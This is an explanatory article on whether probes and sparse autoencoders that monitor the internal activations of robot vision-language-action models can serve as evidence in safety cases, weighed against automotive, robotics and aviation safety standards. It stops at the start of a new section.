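# Can internal feature monitoring of vision and action models support robot safety cases?

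## Robot models, internal monitors and safety cases

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Roboticists use VLAs as policies, meaning the software that chooses a robot's actions. The company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its model of the same name could put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket in homes that were not in its training data. VLAs also fail often, and someone watching the robot can usually see that it failed, for example by missing a cup, but not why.

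An internal monitor is software that runs beside a vision-language-action model (VLA), reads the network's intermediate numbers, and raises an alarm when they look like the start of a failure. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, but internal monitors for VLAs are much newer. Whether such a monitor can support a safety case depends partly on how the network produces a movement and on what information its intermediate numbers contain.

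### From a camera frame to a movement

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight tabletop tasks for a real robot arm, including "put the mushroom on the plate". GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, controls the arm. The model receives the instruction and two images, one from a camera facing the scene and one from a camera on the arm's wrist.

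An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The words of the instruction become vectors too. Researchers call each patch or word a token. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that one picture typically yields a few hundred tokens. All the tokens then pass through the language backbone, a stack of layers with 2 to 7 billion adjustable parameters in most open models. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for the word "mushroom" can come to include information from the patches that show one. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained on web images and text, so the robot demonstrations mainly teach it how to move.

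An action module produces the movement. Some designs generate it as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Most current general-purpose VLAs instead attach a smaller network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over a few steps (ten in π0.5). *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes the same division between backbone and action expert.

The output is a chunk, meaning several consecutive actions at once. Chunks limit the build-up of small errors, smooth the motion and let one pass through the network produce many movements. However, any monitor that depends on the network's internals gets new data only once per chunk. In the simulated tests that Podolinsky and colleagues ran, GR00T-N1.7 returned eight actions for execution at 20 per second, so one chunk lasted 400 milliseconds. The network needed 54 milliseconds to compute it and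 the monitor another 0.12, so a warning could arrive before the arm began the chunk. But if a cup started to slip just after a call, the monitor would have no data about the slip for about 400 milliseconds.

Safety depends just as much on what happens downstream of the network. In the robots described in *π0.5*, the model sends target positions for the arms, gripper and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base, 50 times a second. Simple controllers follow those targets without further trajectory planning or collision detection, so anything that keeps such a robot from hitting a person has to come from the network or from added equipment.

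### Where the activations are

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at its inner layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, which is a lot of data, so monitor designers have to choose what to keep. Podolinsky and colleagues take layer 16 of GR00T-N1.7 or layer 18 of π0.5. They average the tokens of each camera and of the instruction separately, then join the three averages, each 2,048 numbers long, into one vector of 6,144. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector meant to work across many tasks, uses the final layer, just before the network converts its vectors into actions.

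Averaging takes little compute, but it discards where in the image something was. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) therefore process every token separately in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Image patches carry the scene, word tokens carry the instruction, and action tokens carry the coming movement. The choice of layer also matters. According to *Physical AI*, the action expert in GR00T N1, an earlier NVIDIA model, takes its input from the middle of the backbone, so a monitor placed above that point would process activations that play no part in controlling the arm.

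### Networks that perceive and networks that predict

Some of the evidence on internal monitoring comes from vision networks that do not choose actions. Such a network takes an image and returns a description of it, such as the position of a runway edge or the label "pedestrian", and other software decides what to do. Like any other network, it has activations that can be analysed, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) decomposes those of a vision transformer. A vision network's errors are easier to define than a VLA's because an engineer can compare each description with the truth, frame by frame. There are many acceptable ways to reach for a cup, so researchers generally judge a VLA on a whole rollout, which is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or timeout.

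A video model predicts future frames but does not control a robot by itself. Roboticists have begun to build policies around this kind of prediction, called world-action models. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared four of these with three VLAs. Some world-action models generate future scenes and actions together, some generate the future scene first and derive the action from it, and some predict future scenes only during training. A monitor for the last type has no predicted scene to inspect during operation. Mai and colleagues found the clearest future-oriented features in the model that generates the scene first, where the extra computation was also especially noticeable.

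A feature in a video model may represent an event that the model predicts but that never occurs, which complicates safety arguments. *Physical AI* makes the related point that a predicted image of a completed task does not establish that the robot can complete it. A monitor could therefore decode the prediction perfectly and still be wrong about what the robot can or will do.

### Probes and sparse dictionaries

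The simplest tool for extracting something useful from activations is a linear probe. It computes

score = w·z + b

where z is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. With an invented activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) and a constant of 0.5, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Training consists of finding weights for which the score tracks some known quantity. The cost in operation is close to nothing; *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts it at one matrix multiplication per pass through the network.

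Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use such a probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They train it only on successful demonstrations, where the correct value can be calculated from the elapsed time. During operation, the monitor subtracts the share of the task that should remain from the probe's estimate, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a preset threshold. For example, if successful attempts take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds, so a probe output of 0.8 at that moment gives a score of 0.3. The method doesn't require anyone to collect failures, but it may miss a robot that moves quickly towards the wrong object, because such a robot need not fall behind schedule.

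Probes can be nonlinear. Podolinsky and colleagues train a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments. It has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the VLA it monitors.

With a probe, the developer decides in advance what to look for. A sparse dictionary works the other way round: an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the activations, and people or fixed rules attach names afterwards. The motivation is that a network tracks more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder, the usual method, learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few:

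rebuilt activation = constant + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Each u is a direction, and its a measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the a's, and the penalty drives most of them to exactly zero.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dictionary of six directions for a robot that has to pick up a bowl: "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper near the bowl", "gripper closing next", "bowl grasped", "bowl lifted" and "arm going down next". At one frame, their strengths are (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5). The arm is approaching and about to descend, and the gripper is about to close, but "gripper near the bowl" is at zero. An engineer could take this as a sign that the policy is closing the gripper too early, which a single failure score would not reveal.

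Both tools detect that information is present in the activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses it to choose its movements. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from presence alone. One check, which *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies to VLAs, is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

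### Counting alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical test of 100 rollouts, 20 failed and 80 succeeded.

| Outcome | Alarm in time | Alarm too late | False alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 12 | 4 | – | 4 | 20 |
| Succeeded | – | – | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of failures with any alarm, here 16 of 20 (80%). The early detection rate counts only failures with an alarm at or before the failure onset, the first moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over, here 12 of 20 (60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 8 of 80 (10%).

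How far an operator can trust an alarm depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Of the 24 alarms in the table, 16 were genuine. If only 2 rollouts in 100 failed and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in seven would be genuine. The share of genuine alarms therefore falls as the robot becomes more reliable, and operators who get six false alarms for every real one may well stop responding.

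Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random success. With 20 failures and 80 successes, there are 1,600 pairs; if the failure has the higher score in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 on six real-world tasks, so their probe puts roughly one pair in five in the wrong order.

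AUROC can ignore time, which is a problem for safety work. A score that jumps when a dropped glass hits the floor separates failures from successes very well, but it comes too late to prevent the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations on this ground and measure early detection against marked failure onsets. Figures from different papers still can't be compared directly, because the papers define onset differently. Podolinsky and colleagues had a language model mark it from video, at the earliest visible mistake. Ahmed and colleagues compute it by rule, from either the last drop of the object or the point at which a fixed share of successful runs had already reached a stage that the failed run never did. Moving the onset by a second can change which alarms count as early.

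### Failing at a task and causing harm

All these figures depend on how failure is defined, and for most VLA detectors the definition concerns the task. *SAFE* labels a rollout 1 if the robot fails to complete its assigned task and 0 if it succeeds. Podolinsky and colleagues sort failures into ten types, including choosing the wrong object, failing to grasp it, getting stuck and being too slow, but none of the types is an injury. On their real robot, 254 of 399 rollouts failed, and in over half of those failures the gripper never got a secure hold of the object, which is mostly an inconvenience on a tabletop.

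Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. In robotics, this has traditionally meant keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions or excessive force. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that robots with open-ended tasks need a broader definition of safety, because the same act can be safe or dangerous depending on context. Their examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, which a robot may do while carrying out its instructions correctly.

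Training on task labels trains the detector to give a low score, and so raise no alarm, on every successful rollout, including one in which the robot serves the peanuts neatly. An evaluation with the same labels would count any alarm during that rollout as false, so better accuracy cannot fix this problem.

Task failure and harm overlap when, for example, a robot drops a glass. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest matching the response to the riskiest of the failure types that their monitor flags as likely. But a safety argument needs evidence of which task failures are dangerous in the setting at hand and how many of those the monitor catches. If two of the 20 failures in the table above broke a glass near someone's hand, a monitor with an 80% detection rate could still have missed both.

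### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, including car makers and healthcare. A common way to lay one out separates claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a statement that is either true or false, an argument as the rule that connects it to what is known or assumed, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. Safety engineers add the defeater, a reason to doubt one of the steps. An invented example for an arm that unloads glasses beside a canteen worker might run:

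- Claim: the risk that broken glass cuts the worker is acceptably low.
- Argument: glasses break when the grip slips; the monitor gives warning of a slip, and the arm then sets the glass down.
- Evidence: in 200 test slips, the alarm came in time for the arm to do so in 190.
- Defeater: all the test glasses were dry, and wet ones may slip with no warning in the activations.
- Response: repeat the tests with wet glasses, or restrict the claim to dry ones.

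The argument linking evidence to a claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for an AI system because it places evidence directly under a claim about cyberattacks without explaining how the two are connected. A paper that reports a high AUROC and concludes that the robot is safer has much the same gap. It still needs to explain why an alarm leads to less harm, which depends on the robot's brakes, its surroundings and the time available.

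The "stated setting" also limits what a safety case can claim. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, and evidence from dry glasses supports a claim only for a domain limited to dry glasses.

### Three roles for a monitor

In the canteen example, the monitor is a safety function because the claim depends on it, and the argument includes no other protection for the worker if the alarm fails to come. This is the most demanding role for a monitor. The alarm has to precede nearly every dangerous slip, and the robot's response has to reliably make things safer. Safety standards also require such functions to meet a specified level of integrity.

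If a clear screen is added between the arm and the worker, the safety claim rests on the screen, and the monitor becomes a supporting measure that reduces how often glass hits it. The developer can ask for limited credit for that reduction, and the argument still holds if the monitor performs worse than hoped. The reasonable amount of credit depends on whether the monitor fails at the same time as other parts of the system. This is a particular difficulty for an internal monitor, because a smear on the camera lens distorts both the policy's movements and the monitor's input, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

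A monitor can also provide evidence that the safety argument still holds in use, even if it never stops the arm. The operator logs its scores and compares them with those from testing. If alarms become three times as frequent after the canteen buys new glasses, someone should check whether the tests still represent the work. This fits Feakins and colleagues' view of a safety case as a document for a system's whole life, from early development to decommissioning. Lee and colleagues propose linking a safety case's claims to live measurements. The monitor can miss many individual slips and still be useful for this purpose, provided its alarm rate changes when conditions do. Doing this well therefore does not show that it can reliably protect a worker's hands.

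## What safety standards ask of a runtime monitor

An assessor reviewing a safety case has to decide how much a monitor reduces risk, largely by applying published standards. These standards differ between cars, robots and aircraft, but many of their shared ideas come from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software.

IEC 61508 defines a safety function by its result. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) adopts its wording, in which the function is "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in a specific hazardous event. "Detects failures of the VLA" therefore doesn't qualify, but "sets the glass down before it breaks near the worker's hand" might. IEC 61508 also ranks the ways to reduce risk: safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A monitor belongs in the second group, so an assessor may first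 ask why the canteen hasn't chosen a safer design, such as plastic cups.

### Cars: faults and inadequate functions

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in such a situation, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine whether the event is assigned an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D with D the strictest, or needs only ordinary quality management.

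In this scheme, a monitor is a safety mechanism, which detects a fault or limits its effects so that the car stays in or reaches a safe state. Its developer has to show what share of the dangerous faults it covers. At ASIL D, no more than 1% of the hardware's failure rate may come from faults that lead directly to harm and that the safety mechanisms don't cover. Detection and reaction must both fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the moment when a hazardous event becomes possible.

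ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a demanding requirement between independent elements. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at level B, or one at C and one at A. Each element has to fulfil the original requirement by itself, and the engineers have to show that no single cause disables both. A VLA and its internal monitor are hard to treat as such a pair because a common cause, such as the smeared lens, can disable both. When the split is between a function and the mechanism that guards it, the standard also recommends giving the mechanism the higher of the two levels. A developer who wants to keep the VLA at a low level would therefore need to build the monitor to a high one.

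Most of the failures that interest designers of internal monitors aren't malfunctions in this sense. If a network misses a stop sign because of low sun, every component may have worked as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where a function has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must fix the function or restrict its use to address known hazardous scenarios, and do enough testing to make it credible that few unknown hazardous ones remain. An internal monitor could recognise low sun and slow the car down, and a developer can test how reliably it does so. It might also react to a hazard that nobody has thought of, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure how reliably it would do so.

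ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. Most internal monitors are trained models, so a probe meant to catch a network's errors needs safety requirements, suitable training data and tests of its own.

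The specification doesn't specify how good the probe has to be. ISO acknowledges that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead write an assurance argument for each project, which is much the same as a safety case for the car's AI. They derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose architectural measures to meet them, and argue that the combination is effective. A chapter on measures during operation covers safety measures in the vehicle, field data collection, retraining, and periodic re-evaluation of the argument.

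UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also centres on the safety case. One of its tools is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold tied to a particular claim. If a safety case includes the claim that the camera network rarely processes unfamiliar scenes, the operator could count the monitor's alarms per 1,000 kilometres and set a limit. Exceeding the limit wouldn't stop any car, but it would mean that the claim may be false and someone has to investigate.

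### A stop sign within 80 metres

Hawkins (2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. In the example, a self-driving car uses a camera and a neural network to find road signs. Software first cleans up each image and may reject it, for instance if it is too dark or the sensor has dead pixels. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels its type. The results go into a database of nearby objects, which other software uses to plan the car's driving.

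The safety analysis starts with the whole car, as engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They divide that by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet over that distance to get an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they also work out how many correct frames the driving software needs, and how far away the car must be to stop without harsh braking. From this they require the network to correctly detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres. Hawkins describes these steps but doesn't give the figures used in them.

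At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 80 metres in a little under six seconds. Assuming 30 frames per second, that is about 170 frames, and the network may miss the sign in eight or nine of them. Ten misses in a row would be almost impossible if misses were unrelated from frame to frame, but in practice they cluster, because the same glare or branch affects one frame after another. A network could also score 95% over all frames by finding 95 out of 100 signs in every frame and never finding the other five, and the car would drive past those five stop signs. A good test report would therefore give results per sign as well as per frame.

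False detections matter too, since a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. Hawkins's limit appears to allow false detections in up to 1% of frames without a sign. At 30 frames per second, this could mean one about every three seconds, which the driving software has to filter out by comparing frames. A third requirement is that the network place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

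The developers can't train a network directly on metres and braking distances, so they translate the three requirements into one score, mean average precision. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places the boxes. The network must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Someone must also justify why 0.90 is enough to satisfy the original requirements.

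The training and test images come from about 52,000 photographs of German roads, although the car is meant for Britain. The developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain, and add artificial fog, rain and glare where real examples are scarce. People not involved in development prepare a separate set of images for verification. In the verification tests, the chosen network keeps the required precision up to a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins notes that such a result could lead the developers to limit how much fog the car may drive in.

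The example contains no internal monitor, but one could be added in at least two places. The obvious place is the step that rejects bad images, which can already trigger a safe state in the wider vehicle. A check on the image before it enters the network can find dead pixels, but it may pass a clear image that the network handles badly. An internal monitor would run one step later, on the detector's activations, and mark detections as unreliable before they reach the object database.

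The monitor could also enforce the fog limit. Restricting the car to haze below 0.5 is only useful if the car can detect when haze exceeds that level. An invented requirement might be that when haze rises above 0.5, the monitor reports it within half a second in 99% of cases, with no more than one false report per 1,000 kilometres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 7 of the 80 metres in that half second. The limit on false reports is also a safety requirement, for the same reason as the limit on false stop signs. The developer would need plenty of real fog for the tests, because a monitor trained on artificial haze might respond to some quirk of the image editing.

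The ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins reproduces could allow internal feature monitoring to count as a safety measure. They include architectural measures against weaknesses found after deployment, and an argument that the chosen measures work. However, they don't mention activations, and ISO describes the specification as covering machine learning in general without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

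### Robots and the meaning of a performance level

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation with its tools, fences and workpieces. Typical safety functions include the emergency stop, the protective stop and speed monitoring. The 2025 edition states the requirements for such functions more explicitly than the previous one, and relies on ISO 13849 to measure how dependable their control systems are.

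ISO 13849 does so with performance levels from a to e. Each one corresponds to a band for the average rate of dangerous failures.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
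| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

Many safety functions on industrial arms need level d. Whether a function reaches it depends on the expected lifetime of its parts, the share of dangerous faults the system detects, the circuit layout (for example, two channels instead of one) and precautions against common-cause failures. Software has to follow a controlled development process, but it isn't assigned its own failure rate.

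These bands cover dangerous failures of control hardware, such as a relay that sticks or a processor that stops responding. When a neural network mistakes a hand for a cup, no part has failed, so the bands don't cover the mistake. At 400 milliseconds per chunk, GR00T-N1.7 computes 9,000 chunks an hour. If a VLA at that pace made one dangerous misjudgement per million chunks, it would make one about every 111 hours, and the safety controller next to it could still meet level d.

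A developer can likewise run a probe on a computer that meets level d. This shows that the computer will rarely fail to calculate the score, but not how many slipping glasses will get a low score. Testing can't easily supply a comparable number for wrong judgements, because showing with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours of operation without one. Car makers face the same difficulty, since the ISO 26262 target for ASIL D of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour also concerns random hardware failures.

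ISO 13482 is a closer fit for a robot that puts away laundry in someone's home, because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It also uses performance levels, but it treats wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard. This suits a VLA better, because the designer has to consider what happens when the robot picks the wrong object even though its hardware is working. None of the three robot standards lists a neural network's activations as something to monitor.

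### AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, quoted above for its definition of a safety function, does name internal monitors. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes monitors that detect an abnormal input, output or internal state, and its example of an internal state is the strength of neuron activations. A later passage lists internal neuron activations among the information that a monitor can use. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements. A developer can cite it to show that an internal monitor is a recognised type of measure, but not that a particular one is good enough.

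TR 5469 also allows a monitor to use AI, but its developer then has to consider how independent it is from the system it watches. Before building a monitor, developers should know which faults it detects, how those faults show up during operation, how well competing monitors perform, and what the system can do after an alarm. For moving machines, the alarm has to come early enough for the machine to reach a safe state, since a heavy arm can't stop at once. The report warns that networks can be confidently wrong, so activation strength needs careful calibration before anyone reads it as a probability.

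According to another passage, an explanation drawn from a network's middle layers isn't enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it. This applies directly to the probes and sparse dictionaries of the previous section. A clear sign of "bowl grasped" in a middle layer, for example, doesn't show what the action expert does afterwards. The objection applies to using features to explain why the robot is safe. A developer who only wants an alarm can answer it with test results showing that the alarm reliably precedes failures.

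How much evidence a monitor needs depends on its role. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels, and the roles from the canteen example fit them fairly well. If the alarm makes the arm set the glass down and the worker's safety depends on it, the monitor is at level A1, which covers AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-relevant system. If a clear screen protects the worker, the monitor is closer to level C, which covers AI that reduces risk further but whose failure isn't critical. TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as a monitor does when it keeps broken glass away from the screen. A monitor that only collects evidence might count as a diagnostic function at level A2 or as level C, depending on how heavily the safety case relies on its data.

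The report also divides the technology into three classes. Class I technology fits existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit them, but developers can identify extra methods that make up for this. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in January 2024. Deep learning models usually belong to Class II or III, while the code that runs them can be Class I. A linear probe is hard to place in one class because an engineer can easily check its arithmetic, but the meaning of its result depends on a backbone with billions of parameters.

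TR 5469 gives an example of how a neural network might be used in a robot's safety function. On a vehicle that carries materials around a warehouse, a network uses camera images to estimate the distance to everything in view, and ordinary software stops the motor if anything is too close. TR 5469 places the network at level A1 and in Class II. However, this network measures the vehicle's surroundings and belongs to a safety system isolated from the driving software. An internal monitor takes its data from the driving software itself, so the example gives only limited support for using one.

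ISO and IEC are preparing firmer rules in a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the joint working group of AI and functional safety experts behind it. Part 3 will consist of examples. The comment period on the Part 3 committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Committee drafts can still change considerably, so designing to one now is risky. Any requirements for AI-based monitors in the final Part 1 will probably matter more than the passages on activations in TR 5469, because assessors can check compliance with a requirement.

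### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). It leaves advanced automation (Level 3) to a later document. A VLA that acts without a person in charge would be closest to Level 3. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance, though applicants can use it to prepare for approval.

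In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI and opened it for three months of comments, with a second planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

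In flight, a monitor can check a system's inputs, its outputs or its situation representation. For example, in a system that finds the runway in camera images to guide a landing, an input monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. An output monitor checks whether the reported runway position is plausible, given the last one and the aircraft's speed. The situation representation is the system's overall picture of the aircraft and its surroundings, which a monitor can check for contradictions.

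Of these, the input has the clearest backing. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), a summary from the German Aerospace Center, lists two points under certification guidance: mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions during operation, and a check that these match the training distribution. Neither mentions activations. An internal monitor could still contribute, because unusual activations can indicate an unusual image, but its developer would have to show that it detects the relevant conditions better than a simpler check of visibility or brightness.

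The situation representation can be a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which conventional software can store and check. It does not have to be a network's activations, so even an explicit requirement to monitor it would not, by itself, give a developer credit for a probe on a hidden layer.

### Five demands on any monitor

Cars, warehouse vehicles and aircraft have little in common, but the demands on their monitors overlap a great deal. For the arm that unloads glasses in the canteen, they might look like this, with invented figures:

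| Demand | Possible requirement for the canteen arm |
|---|---|
| A specified function | When a glass starts to slip, the arm sets it down before losing its grip. |
| Known coverage | This works for at least 95% of the slips that could break a glass within the worker's reach. |
| Bounded response time | The arm starts to lower the glass within 150 milliseconds of the start of the slip. |
| Independence | No single fault both causes a slip and suppresses the alarm. |
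| Evidence for the stated domain | The tests include wet and dry glasses of every type in use, under the canteen's lighting. |

The earlier example had 190 successes in 200 test slips, or exactly 95%. With so few tests, the true success rate could easily be lower, and a developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it is at least about 92%.

The response time is a problem for a monitor that gets new activations only every 400 milliseconds. A glass that falls 30 centimetres hits the table after about 250 milliseconds. The developer could run the network more often, add a slip sensor to the gripper, or limit the claim to slips with an earlier warning sign, such as a poor grasp.

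Independence is the hardest requirement for an internal monitor to meet, and more tests of the same kind won't establish it. For each fault that could affect both the model and its monitor, such as a dirty lens or a frozen processor, the developer has to show that the monitor still works or that something else protects the worker.

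## The case for counting internal monitors as safety evidence

Some researchers think that a safety case for a neural network needs evidence from inside the network. They argue as follows:

1. Tests can show that a network gives right answers, but not that it bases them on sound cues.
2. An image can look normal, and the output can look confident, when the network has missed what matters in the scene.
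3. The activations contain signs of this.
4. A monitor of the activations therefore supplies evidence that input and output checks cannot.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to put this argument into practice. Other work supports the argument's individual steps to differing degrees.

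### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf. It should pull vertically if another book lies on top of the target, and horizontally otherwise. In the training demonstrations, each motion mostly occurred against one background colour. The researchers tested the robot only against white, the colour that went with horizontal pulls. It succeeded in only 44% of attempts because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. A test with the original mix of backgrounds would probably have produced a better score and hidden the problem.

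Vision networks take similar shortcuts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model can match a person's score on fishing photographs but fail on photographs of fish underwater.

Checking the training data for misleading patterns doesn't settle the matter either. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. Some models ignored the instruction and did the task that went with the camera view, but SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never made this mistake. SmolVLA's backbone mattered, but a backbone's general benchmark score did not predict which models would take the shortcut.

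In the robot examples, researchers found the shortcut by testing because they knew which cue to change, but a runway network might depend on any of thousands of cues. Valentin and colleagues cite DO-178C, the standard for commercial aircraft software, for the point that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. For ordinary software, engineers also review the design and the code. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calls for a comparable check on the inner components of AI models.

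### Normal image, confident output, wrong answer

A common safeguard is to reject out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined how much safety a perfect detector of such inputs would provide, using the known labels of their test images to simulate one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because those errors occurred on images that counted as familiar.

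Output checks miss different errors. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that predicts the position of each runway corner and the uncertainty of each prediction. Because such a network can be confident but badly wrong on unfamiliar images, they added a geometric check. Software finds the aircraft position that best fits the predicted corners, calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from there, and compares the two sets of corners. If the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, no aircraft position fits well and the software rejects the prediction.

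The check works less well when the corner errors are correlated. If all the corners shift together, they may still match how the runway would look from another position. The software would then accept the prediction and calculate the wrong position for the aircraft.

### Signs of a shortcut in the activations

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the camera shortcut inside their VLAs. They averaged the final-layer activations for each of the two normal pairings, task A with view A and task B with view B. Then they gave the model the instruction for task A with view B, and calculated

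margin = (distance to the A average − distance to the B average) / distance between the averages

Suppose the new activation is 6 units from the A average and 2 from the B average, and the averages are 5 apart. The margin is (6 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. A positive margin means the activation is closer to the B average, which goes with the camera view, so the robot will probably do the wrong task.

Gerigk and colleagues calculated an average margin for each of 21 combinations of model and camera difference, using only the first image of each attempt, and compared it with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.83, which means that, ignoring ties, the two measures put about 91% of pairs of combinations in the same order. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a shortcut before the robot moves. However, they had to know about the camera cue to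 construct the two averages, so the method can confirm a suspected shortcut but not discover an unknown one.

### What an internal monitor adds to input checks

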